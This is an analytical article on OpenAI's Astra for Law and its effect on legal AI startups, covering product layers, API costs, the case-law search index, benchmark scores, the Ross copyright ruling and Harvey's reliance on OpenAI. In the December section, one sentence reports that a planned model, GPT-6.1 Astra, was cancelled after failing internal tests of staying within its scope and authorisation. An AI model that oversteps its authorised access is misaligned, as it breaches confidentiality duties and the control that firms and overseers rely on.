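# The effect of OpenAI's Astra for Law on legal AI startups

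## The legal AI market and OpenAI's entry into it

Astra for Law is a version of OpenAI's general AI model, GPT-6 Astra, for legal research and drafting. OpenAI launched it on 17 September 2026 and pitched it both to law firms and to the software companies that already sell AI to law firms. Some of those companies, including the startups Harvey and Legora, run their products on OpenAI's models, so since the launch OpenAI has been both supplying them and selling to their customers.

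The effect of Astra for Law on legal AI startups depends on what goes into a legal AI product and how much of it OpenAI can now supply without them. OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the few companies, including Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general models. A legal AI vendor is any company that sells AI software to lawyers, whether a startup or a century-old legal publisher. Until 2026, the labs mostly made the models and the vendors turned them into products law firms could use.

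### What goes into a legal AI product

Lawyers using these products see a text box much like ChatGPT's. Behind it are a general language model, a collection of legal sources, the firm's own documents, preset workflows for common tasks, and access controls. Very few vendors make all of these themselves.

An ordinary job for lawyers is to check, before a client buys a company, which of the target's supply contracts let the supplier terminate if the target's ownership changes. There might be 200 contracts to check.

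The software starts with the permissions of the lawyer using it. Firms act for clients whose interests conflict, so they keep "ethical walls", barriers that stop the lawyers on one matter from opening the files of another. The firm's document system usually holds these permissions, and the vendor has to make its product apply them. Vendors also add their own settings. Harvey, for example, announced finer controls for administrators in November 2025.

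Next, the software needs the contracts, which are stored in a document-management system such as iManage or NetDocuments, or in the online data room that the seller opened for the deal. The vendor supplies a connector that fetches them, turns scanned pages into text and stores the result where the rest of the software can search it. Harvey's document store is called Vault, and in June 2026 Harvey announced a library of connectors to outside systems.

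The lawyer's question is too vague to put to a model 200 times, so a workflow breaks it into fixed steps: find any clause on change of control or assignment, quote it, record whether it lets the supplier terminate or only requires the supplier's consent, and flag contracts where the wording is unclear. The vendor writes most workflows, and firms adapt them with their playbooks, which are written positions on the wording they will accept. The output is often a grid with a row for each contract and a column for each question. Legora sells a spreadsheet interface like this as Tabular Review. The Law Institute of Victoria's *Generative AI in the Law Snapshot* (2026) lists it among the company's tools, along with a document editor, a research tool and add-ins for Word and Outlook.

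The vendor's software first uses the model at this point, sending it each question and the text of the contract through an API, the paid interface that lets a software company use a lab's model in its own product. The lab's servers send back an answer, and the lab charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and says the model can take in at most 1,050,000 tokens at once.

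If a contract runs to 15,000 tokens, or about 25 pages, then 200 contracts come to 3 million tokens. That is nearly three times what the model can take at once, so the software has to feed them in one at a time or in batches. By a rough estimate, a single pass over all of them costs $30, and a 1,000-token answer for each contract adds $10. Real products will cost more to run, because they call the model several times per document and the model's reasoning adds to the output, but the total is still small compared with what a law firm charges for the same review. A firm that pays a vendor much more than this is paying mostly for the other layers.

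The model is also the easiest layer to replace. Harvey announced support in the same product for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

The wording of some of the 200 contracts will not settle the question. A clause may forbid the target to "assign" the contract without specifying whether a merger counts as an assignment, so the answer depends on the law that governs the contract. The product cannot safely rely on the model's training data for that law, because GPT-6 Astra's data stops at 30 April 2026 and omits later decisions, and language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist. In a step called retrieval, the product searches a legal search index, which is a store of cases, statutes and rules, and passes the relevant text to the model along with the question. A careful product also checks each case in a citator,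 a service that shows whether a decision is still good law and how later courts treated it.

Legal publishers have traditionally supplied this layer because they own the large databases and the accompanying editorial notes. Vendors have been working to supply it themselves. In July 2025, Harvey announced sources for nine countries, including Germany and Australia, and in June 2026 it announced a US case-law product.

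A lawyer then reads the grid, opens the doubtful contracts and corrects the mistakes. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a trade-press article from the week of that model's release, sensibly describes such tools as already very useful so long as an experienced lawyer supervises. It is still unclear how light that supervision can become, and the answer matters to the whole business of law as much as to the software.

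"Wrapper" is a disparaging term among founders and investors for a company whose product sits between an AI lab's model and the user. *Legal AI* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital, says founders worried that this layer of the industry was finished when Anthropic launched its own legal tools in May 2026. A lab can add the work around the model itself and sell directly to law firms, unless the permissions, connectors, workflows and sources are hard to build and harder to maintain. In that case, the vendor keeps its place however good the model gets.

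### Who sells to lawyers

Harvey and Legora are general assistants that aim to handle research, drafting and document review for a whole firm in one product, built on models they pay AI labs to use. Smaller companies sell similar products. One is August, a New York startup founded in 2024 with $7 million in funding, whose workspace handles review, drafting and research using a firm's own precedents, according to Stanford Law School's index of legal technology companies.

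The research publishers Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, and LexisNexis built their businesses by selling access to annotated law. Both now also sell AI assistants that draw on it.

Document and e-discovery companies hold the material lawyers work on. iManage and NetDocuments store law firms' files, while Relativity sells software for sorting through the many emails and records that the parties to a lawsuit must hand over.

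Specialists each do one task. Ironclad manages companies' contracts, and Pincites marks up contracts with proposed changes. A guest writer on the news site LawSites put the number of these focused tools in the hundreds.

Legal technology companies were already moving into each other's markets before OpenAI arrived. Filevine, which makes case-management software, bought Pincites. Harvey moved into case law, a market held by legal publishers, and Thomson Reuters, one of those publishers, launched its own AI model, Thomson 1.0, in August 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026). (Thomson Reuters owns Reuters.) A vendor facing Astra for Law in September therefore had other competitors too, and they may have caused any trouble it has had since.

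### From Boehmig's hiring to GPT-6 Astra

The first public sign of OpenAI's plans for law came in June 2026, when Jason Boehmig, co-founder of the legal software vendor Ironclad, announced on LinkedIn that he had joined OpenAI and was "leading product for the legal vertical" (a vertical is the market for a single industry or profession). LawSites' *Ironclad founder Jason Boehmig joins OpenAI to develop products* (2026) reports that he was a corporate lawyer at Fenwick & West, founded Ironclad in 2014 with the software engineer Cai Wangwilt, and stepped down as its chief executive in 2025, after the company's valuation had reached $3.2 billion. According to his LinkedIn profile at the time, he remained Ironclad's executive chairman, so he still had a seat on its board while leading OpenAI's legal products.

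Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* interpreted the appointment as a sign that OpenAI wanted to compete directly for a larger share of the legal market. The move was unsurprising, since OpenAI had been shifting over the previous year from supplying models to selling industry-specific workflows and agents. That interpretation has held up well, though OpenAI had no legal product to show in June.

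OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. A limited set of organisations had access on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days, according to an OpenAI statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The API price matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Willison, 2026), so list price gave vendors no reason to choose one lab over the other.

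A week after the release, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers about using the model at work, said that companies usually get nothing out of AI until they have put their data in order, changed how they work and connected the AI to their other software, and that "Astra changes that." The claim was uncomfortable for legal AI vendors, because that preparation, design and integration is most of what they do. But it was also marketing, and the legal product OpenAI launched a few days later came with a search index, special instructions, dozens of integrations and a team of engineers working inside law firms. OpenAI evidently also thought that lawyers needed more than the model alone.

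### The launch of Astra for Law

OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents the product as "a new foundation" on which law firms and legal technology companies can build. Riley's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (2026) explains that OpenAI added a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis to its existing model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also added plugins, which let ChatGPT search or act in another company's software, and made privacy commitments.

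Set against the layers of a legal AI product, the offer looked like this on launch day:

| Layer | Usual supplier | What OpenAI offered | State on 17 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | A frontier lab | GPT-6 Astra | On sale in ChatGPT and through the API |
| Legal sources | A publisher, or the vendor | An index of US cases, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions | Open to selected firms |
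| The firm's documents | The document system, through the vendor's connector | 26 plugins from partners such as iManage, Relativity and Clio | Launched; Thomson Reuters' connector for CoCounsel Legal in preview |
| Workflows | The vendor and the firm | Instructions for legal analysis; nine further plugins with 47 skills from lawyers and legal engineers | Instructions open to selected firms; plugins launched |
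| Access and privacy controls | The firm's systems and the vendor | No data retention on the API for eligible firms; no human review of ChatGPT Enterprise use by default | On offer; design of ethical walls still in progress |
| The legal configuration for use in vendors' products | (none) | An API version, gpt-6-astra-law | Promised, with no date or price |

OpenAI had something to offer in every row of the table, where previously it had filled only the first, but how much it offered varied considerably. The index covers only US law, so a firm in Stockholm or Sydney gains little from it. For documents, OpenAI depends on partners. iManage still holds the files, and a plugin lets ChatGPT access them. On ethical walls, OpenAI was still working with the law firm Latham & Watkins at launch on how permissions and client instructions should operate. A large firm would want that settled before using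 the product on confidential matters.

Very few lawyers could use the legal configuration at first. Selected firms had access through a programme called Trusted Access, inside ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), where the model was listed as GPT-6 Astra Law. Other firms could contact a legal sales team. ChatGPT for Word, an add-in for the program in which lawyers do most of their writing, went on general release the same day. A week later, the legal configuration was available only in the United States, with more countries expected soon (Taylor, 2026, *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law*).

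OpenAI also had engineers at individual firms, building tools on ChatGPT Enterprise, its subscription for large organisations. At Sullivan & Cromwell they built an agreement analyser that reviews new deals using the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents, then proposes changes to the text. At Ropes & Gray they worked on deal diligence, the kind of review in the example of the 200 supply contracts. These are core tasks for legal AI vendors, but here OpenAI worked directly with the law firms. Both were custom projects at some of the richest law firms in the world, and few firms can expect OpenAI engineers to build software for them. A mid-sized firm could not have bought the Sullivan & Cromwell analyser in September instead of a Harvey subscription.

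Legal AI vendors could already use the general GPT-6 Astra model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published six days after the launch, describes Harvey using it to draft from court information, law-firm documents and case-law research. OpenAI said that Harvey and Legora, as API customers, "will be able to" build on the legal configuration, but for the time being selected law firms had a version of the model that the specialist vendors serving them did not. It is less clear how much this handicapped the vendors, since Harvey already had its own case law and workflows to combine with the general model.

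### What had changed by December

On 17 November, two months after the launch, OpenAI announced a new version of the product and let every ChatGPT Enterprise customer request access (*Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, 2026). The product was still not on general sale, because OpenAI had to approve each request. But the pool of possible users grew from a list of selected firms to every organisation with an Enterprise subscription, including law firms and large companies with their own legal departments.

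The underlying model very probably changed too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day, and the web address of the Astra for Law announcement contains the number 6-2. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had first planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled it after the model fell short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its scope and authorisation. This failing is particularly important to law firms because much of their duty to clients consists of keeping people, and now software, out of files they are not authorised to open. Vendors that build on OpenAI's models also depend on its release schedule, so any that had planned their autumn around the next Astra had to wait.

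GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper than its predecessor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives API prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than in September. At those rates, the single pass over 200 contracts costs $32 instead of $40. The saving may be much larger in practice because the new models also use fewer output tokens. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored better than its predecessor on one test of professional work at under a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday tasks, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Astra's prices. A vendor could reasonably use Sol for the simple questions in a contract review and Astra for the hard ones.

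Every vendor that rents the model gets this discount, and so do its competitors. Riley also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce documents that follow the conventions of professions including law, so the model now does a little of the formatting work that vendors used to do themselves. The $8 and $40 rates are for the general model. They don't indicate what OpenAI will charge Harvey or Legora for the legal configuration, gpt-6-astra-law, where the price would have to cover the search index as well as the model.

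## The legal search index and companies that sell research

The search index comes closer than any other part of Astra for Law to replacing something other companies already sell. Before September, companies with a searchable collection of American law had something ChatGPT lacked. How much they could now lose depends on which parts of legal research the index does, and how well.

### From a question to a cited answer

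Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, runs a public leaderboard for legal research. Its page, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), includes a sample question about refrigerated trailers. A Virginia haulage company chose two trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company bought them and leased them to the haulier for 60 months. Four months after delivery, the compressors failed. The manufacturer then went bankrupt and stopped honouring its warranty. The lease makes the payments "absolute and unconditional", but the haulier has stopped paying. Can the haulier withhold payment, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

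Research software starts with a search. The question doesn't contain the term "finance lease", on which the answer depends, so a keyword search for "trailer" and "compressor" would mostly find disputes about trailers and compressors. Semantic search avoids this problem by turning every passage in the collection into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A good model will also infer the likely legal term and search for that.

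Next the software has to choose passages, because the useful part of a long opinion may be a single paragraph. Here the central text is section 8.2A-407 of the Virginia Code, which makes a business customer's promises under a finance lease irrevocable once it accepts the goods. But the section only applies if the lease meets the definition of a finance lease, which is in another section, so the software has to find both. The haulier's lease meets the definition, partly because the finance company gave the haulier its purchase contract before the haulier signed.

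The software must then determine whether each authority binds the court. The Virginia statute does. One model's answer, which Vals AI published in full, also cites a 2011 Iowa decision about the same Uniform Commercial Code. A Virginia judge may find the Iowa decision persuasive but is free to ignore it. The software must also check whether a later case or amendment has changed the rule, because that information isn't in the text of the old case.

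Last, the model drafts the answer and cites a source for each proposition. Its answer is that the haulier must keep paying and pursue its complaint in the manufacturer's bankruptcy. The published answer explained the reason for the rule using the official comment to the uniform code, which the model had found on a Kansas government website. The comment is expert commentary rather than law, and it was available there for free.

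A search index helps most with finding documents and choosing passages. It helps much less with deciding which legal authorities are binding and on whom, work that legal publishers have profited from for over a century.

### What the index contains

The index covers more than 230 million URLs of US law, Riley reports, and OpenAI adds sources daily. That count is a poor guide to how much case law the index contains, since every section of a statute and every agency decision can have its own URL. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* describes an open dataset that had 8.3 million American court decisions, so most of the 230 million URLs must lead to something other than a court opinion.

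The case law comes from CourtListener, a free database run by the Free Law Project, an American non-profit founded in 2010. CourtListener reportedly covers more than 99.9% of published US precedential case law. That figure excludes the many decisions that courts mark as not binding on later cases, as well as most of what trial courts produce, which is unpublished.

Within those limits the coverage is close to total, though lawyers still need the printed books for some cases. *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) explains that about 200 programs watch court websites and copy new decisions almost immediately. These copies lack the official volume and page numbers, which exist only once a decision appears in a printed reporter. About 20 states avoid the problem by issuing their own citations. For older cases, CourtListener has the collection that Harvard's law library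 digitised, which ends in 2018. The Free Law Project is buying and scanning the books published since then to fill the gap. By April 2026 it had scanned over 200,000 pages and was aiming for 2.5 million by the autumn. A missing page number is a minor problem for a lawyer filing a brief, and it is becoming less common.

OpenAI has no exclusive claim on any of this. The Free Law Project connected CourtListener to Anthropic's Claude in May 2026 (O'Diah, 2026, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*) and announced the same for Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August (Free Law Project, 2026). A separate CourtListener plugin for ChatGPT arrived on the day Astra for Law launched. *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT* (Dahlberg, 2026) quotes the organisation's director, Michael Lissner, on its mission of bringing good research tools "to everybody". The charity also lets anyone download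 its ready-made embeddings of the case law, though each download costs it about $200 in fees to Amazon (Free Law Project, 2025).

Free case law lets a company start selling legal research without first paying a publisher or scanning a library. Even a two-person startup can begin with the same cases as OpenAI, and some already have. The companies that entered the market this way are the most exposed to OpenAI's index, because OpenAI could collect the same material cheaply too.

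### OpenAI's test

OpenAI tested the product on Vals AI's benchmark, which Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Legal Research Bench*. Fifteen practising US attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four attorney-hours on each. Each question has a model answer and a list of the things a correct answer must contain, with an average of 9.4 items per list. A response passes only if it contains every item and its citations are correct.

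This way of marking is strict. If a model meets each requirement 93% of the time and its misses are independent, it passes 0.93⁹, or about 52%, of questions with nine requirements. So a model can score near 50% even when its answers are mostly right. Strict marking is still justified in law, because a memo that omits the controlling exception can do more harm than one that is obviously bad. Many of the omissions were also serious. Drozdov and colleagues found that the models missed at least one requirement in the most important category on 29.5% of questions. In another 4.3% of runs, the answer met every requirement but a citation was invalid or led to the wrong authority.

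OpenAI tested Astra for Law and GPT-6 Astra with web search alone on 200 questions from the private validation set, which Vals AI licenses to interested companies. With both systems at their highest reasoning effort, Astra for Law passed 54.0% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra passed 38.7% (Riley). Astra for Law therefore passed about 40% more questions.

With 200 questions, some of that gap could be luck. The standard error is about 3.5 points for the first score and 3.4 for the second. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.4²), or about 4.9 points, for the difference. The 95% margin is then roughly 10 points either way, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 25 points. This margin is probably somewhat too wide, because both systems answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.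 OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, since 38.7% of 200 is 77.4 questions. The product is very likely better than the plain model with web search, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

OpenAI also measured search quality. On case-law questions, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases. A second test, on different, audited data, checked whether it also found the right passages within the right opinions, and the gain was up to 54%. (This figure is unrelated to the 54% of questions passed.) Both gains are relative, so they are hard to interpret without the starting point. Finding 24% more could mean going from 50 cases in a hundred to 62, or from 10 to about 12. "Up to" also suggests that the second gain was smaller in other settings. Still, both improvements are what one would expect if the index helped.

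Astra for Law differs from the plain model in both its index and its instructions for legal analysis, so the 15.3-point difference between them can't be attributed to the index alone. OpenAI also compared the product only with its own model searching the open web, not with Westlaw, Lexis or any startup's research tool. The test therefore doesn't show whether a vendor that had spent years on legal search would have scored below 38.7%, above 54% or somewhere in between.

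Astra for Law also failed 92 of the 200 questions (46%). A lawyer who receives one of its memos doesn't know whether it is one of the failures until someone has checked it.

### How other models and products compare

The plain GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42% on Vals AI's own leaderboard, nearly the same as in OpenAI's test, even though Vals AI's software gives every model a CourtListener search tool as well as web search. Adding the case law therefore seems to have helped this model very little. This is only weak evidence, because the questions were different (Vals AI reserves another 208 for the leaderboard) and the settings may have been too. But it suggests that Astra for Law benefited more from how OpenAI organised the search and instructed the model than from having the cases.

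Astra for Law was not on the leaderboard as of 5 November 2026. These general models were, all using the same generic tools:

| Model | Maker | Questions passed | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 55.77% | $8.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | Meta | 55.29% | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 55.29% | $6.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 55.29% | $23.06 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 54.81% | $6.45 |
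| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 39.42% | $10.58 |

Only two questions separate first place from fifth. Vals AI sampled its question sets to have the same mix of subjects and difficulty, so these scores can be roughly compared with OpenAI's 54%. OpenAI's legal configuration raised a model that was mediocre at this task only to about the level that rivals' general models reach with a free case-law database and web search.

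A research startup doesn't need OpenAI's index to match OpenAI's score, since it can rent Meta's model for 59 cents a question and connect it to CourtListener. But a law firm's own IT department could do much the same. If five general models from three companies tie at the top using generic tools, it is becoming hard for anyone to charge much for searching public law and writing up an answer. The scores are also changing quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the thirteen models in the original paper, all released by June, is now in 25th place with 43.75%.

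Search remains essential. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the tools and made the models answer from memory, the pass rate fell by an average of 22.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Legal research companies were right that a chatbot without tools could not replace them, but the labs now sell chatbots with tools.

Independent tests of legal products are scarcer and older. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* include an October 2025 comparison of products on 200 US research questions, with half the score for accuracy, 40% for citing relevant and valid law and 10% for presentation. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists the participants as ChatGPT and three small research companies, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four beat the human lawyers. Counsel Stack came first by a small margin,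 and ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialists, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Eleven months before OpenAI had a legal index, the specialists' lead over the general product was already down to a few points, so Astra for Law can hardly have caused most of the narrowing.

The largest research companies are missing from the comparison. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis chose not to take part, and vLex agreed to enter its Vincent assistant but withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Vals AI's first study, in February 2025, included vLex, Harvey and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). vLex's withdrawal doesn't prove that Vincent did badly, but the absence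 of all three companies leaves buyers without the most useful comparison.

Vendors' own tests don't fill the gap. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes attorneys reviewing CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander is a vice president at Thomson Reuters, which designed the benchmark. Harvey's research benchmark consists of US case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. Because Harvey picked problems the models had failed, the benchmark is a sensible way to find weaknesses but can't show how good general models are.

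### What remains scarce

A lawyer's research subscription has always bundled public law with material that somebody had to write, buy or dig out of a courthouse. OpenAI's index takes the scarcity out of the public part:

| Material | In OpenAI's index? | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Published court opinions | Yes | Anyone using CourtListener |
| Statutes, regulations and court rules | Yes | Governments, publishers and most research startups |
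| Lists of which cases cite which | Available through the separate CourtListener plugin | Publishers and several startups |
| Judgements on whether a case is still good law | No citator | Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis; Descrybe offers a version |
| Headnotes and treatises | No | The publishers that wrote them |
| State trial-court records | Not among the listed sources | Trellis, among others |
| Foreign law | Mostly no | National publishers, vLex, Harvey for some countries |

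The publishers stress the lower rows of the table. At the launch, Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, said that lawyers need "more than access to information" (Riley). His company has a commercial interest in that claim, but he is right about what the index leaves out.

Citators, usually the first example given, may be a weaker defence than publishers hope. Lists of citing cases are already free. A citator adds a judgement about how a later court treated the decision, such as whether it overruled the decision or only distinguished it. A model can read the citing cases and try to make that judgement. Drozdov and colleagues found that questions about whether a rule is still good law were no harder for the models than average, with a pass rate of 28.7%. The models did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, often conflicting ones, where the pass rate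 was 20.4%, against 29.9% for the rest.

This doesn't make the citator obsolete. Lawyers pay for it largely to confirm that nothing has happened to a case, which is hard to establish by searching. A pass rate below 30% is also too low to rely on. But the result does suggest that the more durable asset may be the treatise, in which an expert has already worked out how the conflicting cases fit together. Meanwhile, the Free Law Project is working on an open-source citator. Gao writes in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* that the collection of its training data is in the "home stretch". If the citator works, OpenAI and every startup will gain free access to another scarce resource at the same time.

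Counsel Stack, the small company that won Vals AI's 2025 comparison, looks the most exposed. Counsel Stack's *The law library, inside ChatGPT* offers a connector that lets ChatGPT search over 12 million cases, statutes and regulations, follow the citations between them and check every cite. Apart from the cite-checking, this is very close to what OpenAI's index does, and Counsel Stack is selling it inside OpenAI's own product. Its best protection for now is that most lawyers can't get Astra for Law. A solo practitioner on a ChatGPT Pro plan can install Counsel Stack's connector, but Astra for Law is only for Enterprise customers whose request OpenAI approves. If OpenAI ever puts the index into ordinary paid plans, Counsel Stack would lose that protection at once. This prediction is based on what the company sells, not on an observed loss of customers.

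Descrybe, another small research company, markets analysis of legal texts more than access to them. "Access to primary law is only the beginning," the company says on its website, where it advertises structured records of courts, legal issues and later treatment. In July, two months before the launch, it put its research tools into ChatGPT, including treatment analysis and quotation verification, as LawNext's *Descrybe Brings Verified Legal Research to ChatGPT* (2026) reports. OpenAI's index helps least with those tasks. Descrybe has a head start, but it derives its signals from public cases, so a lab with a strong model could do the same if it were willing to spend the money.

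Trellis collects records from US state trial courts and says it has more than 2.5 billion of them. Legal Tech Monitor's *Having Already Launched a Claude Connector, Trellis Extends AI Access* (2026) notes that models' general training does not include this data. Precedential opinions mostly come from appeals courts, so they are little help to a litigator who wants to know how a particular county judge tends to rule on a certain motion. A better ChatGPT may well help a company like Trellis, since it gives more people a reason to want the records.

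Vincent is the hardest of these products to classify. Clio, which sells practice-management software mostly to smaller firms, acquired it by buying vLex, a research publisher whose library covers many countries. OpenAI's US index competes with Vincent on questions about American law, but not on Spanish or British ones. Because vLex withdrew from Vals AI's comparison, there is no recent independent score showing that Vincent does better than a general model on American questions. Clio also holds the files and calendars of the firms that use its software, so it can offer Vincent as part of a product lawyers already use every day, while Counsel Stack and Descrybe have to persuade lawyers to buy research on its own.

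The index most hurts companies whose main asset was a convenient way to search public American law. Companies that sell their own writing, hard-to-get records or another country's law lose much less, and they gain a possible sales channel in ChatGPT.

### Ross Intelligence and the publishers' notes

Twelve days after OpenAI's launch, a US appeals court made it much riskier for a research startup to try to get the missing layer by training a model on the publishers' notes.

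Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup. Its software took a question in plain English and returned relevant passages from judicial opinions. Ross had about ten million public-domain opinions but lacked examples to teach the software which passage answers which question.

Ross got them from a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw to write the questions. A headnote is an editor's short statement of a point of law in a case, and Westlaw links it to the passage it summarises. The passages labelled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnotes. In effect, Ross's software learned from matches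 between questions and passages that Westlaw's editors had already made.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross, and on 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The judge called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used its material for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

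Ross's product never showed users a headnote. It returned only passages from the opinions, which are in the public domain. The court still found infringement because Ross had copied headnotes while preparing its training data. Other companies that do the same could be liable even if their users never see the copied material.

The ruling is also narrow. It concerns 2,243 headnotes from a batch of 2,830. The trial judge selected them because the memo questions were so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the opinions, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. A headnote that mostly repeats the court's own words would make a harder case. The decision binds only the federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, though many American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Ross's software was also not generative AI, since it produced no new text.

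People disagree about how far the reasoning reaches. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* observes, but copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the ruling could weaken fair use defenses in generative AI cases. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody can own the expression, because owning it would amount to owning the idea. The objection has some merit, because an accurate one-sentence statement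 of a legal rule can't vary very much. But the court had evidence that these headnotes differed considerably from the opinions, and it found a creative spark in them.

For generative AI companies, much may depend on how closely the product competes with the source. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that a product that writes poems and debugs code is nothing like a legal database. That argument is weaker for a legal research product, because it competes with Westlaw for the same task, as Ross did. This matters only if the company trained on a publisher's notes.

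Legal AI startups can still train on the opinions themselves. They can pay lawyers to write questions, or have a language model generate questions from each opinion and ask lawyers to check a sample. Ross was working before models could do that well, so startups now have less reason to take the shortcut it took. The Free Law Project's scanning software, Blackletter, removes the publishers' editorial material, including the notes, from each page before the text goes into CourtListener (Palin), which is OpenAI's main source of cases.

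The ruling applies equally to OpenAI and the startups, since neither may use headnotes without permission. But a company with OpenAI's revenue can license the notes or hire lawyers to write new ones, and a company with a few million dollars probably can't do either on a useful scale. The publishers clearly benefit, because the ruling made their private notes safer in September, the same month that OpenAI's index made their public law less valuable.

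### The Casetext suit

Days after the Ross decision, a California law firm sued Thomson Reuters, accusing it of breaking antitrust law by buying Casetext, an AI research company, for $650 million and then closing its platform to eliminate a rising competitor to Westlaw, according to Law360 Pulse's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal*. The title refers to a "killer acquisition", in which an established company buys a young rival to get rid of it. LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026) discusses the two cases together.

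These are allegations, and Thomson Reuters can readily reply that it did not simply shut down what it bought, since CoCounsel, the assistant it now sells, began as a Casetext product. The purchase dates from 2023 and can't be an effect of Astra for Law. But the suit matters to research startups that the index has put under pressure, because selling to a publisher is one of the few good options for a company whose search tool has become easy to copy. If the law firm wins, or if the case even goes far enough to become expensive, publishers will be more cautious about buying such startups. However, Thomson Reuters could now point to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as evidence that Westlaw has plenty of competition.

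## Harvey and Legora as OpenAI's customers and competitors

Harvey and Legora sell more than research, so OpenAI's search index threatens them less than it threatens a company like Counsel Stack. But they buy models from OpenAI, which is now courting their customers. By May 2025, lawyers at eight of the ten highest-grossing American law firms were using Harvey, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI prepared its legal tools with firms from the same small group at the top of the market, including Cooley and Wachtell Lipton, Reuters reported at the launch.

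A supplier that competes with its customers can hurt them through its prices. It can also give its own product new models first, keep useful features to itself, or study how customers use what they buy and copy them. OpenAI has done some of this to Harvey and Legora in a mild form, while the rest is so far only feared.

### How Harvey and Legora came to rely on OpenAI

Harvey's founders are Winston Weinberg, a former litigator at O'Melveny & Myers, and Gabriel Pereyra, an AI researcher formerly at Google and Meta. Before they had a company, they used GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to answer 100 landlord-tenant questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit. They showed the answers to three landlord-tenant attorneys without mentioning AI, and the attorneys would have sent 86 of the answers to a client unedited. The founders emailed this result to OpenAI's general counsel and met OpenAI's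 leadership in July 2022. That November, the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI manages, led Harvey's first funding round of $5 million (Contrary Research has the full story).

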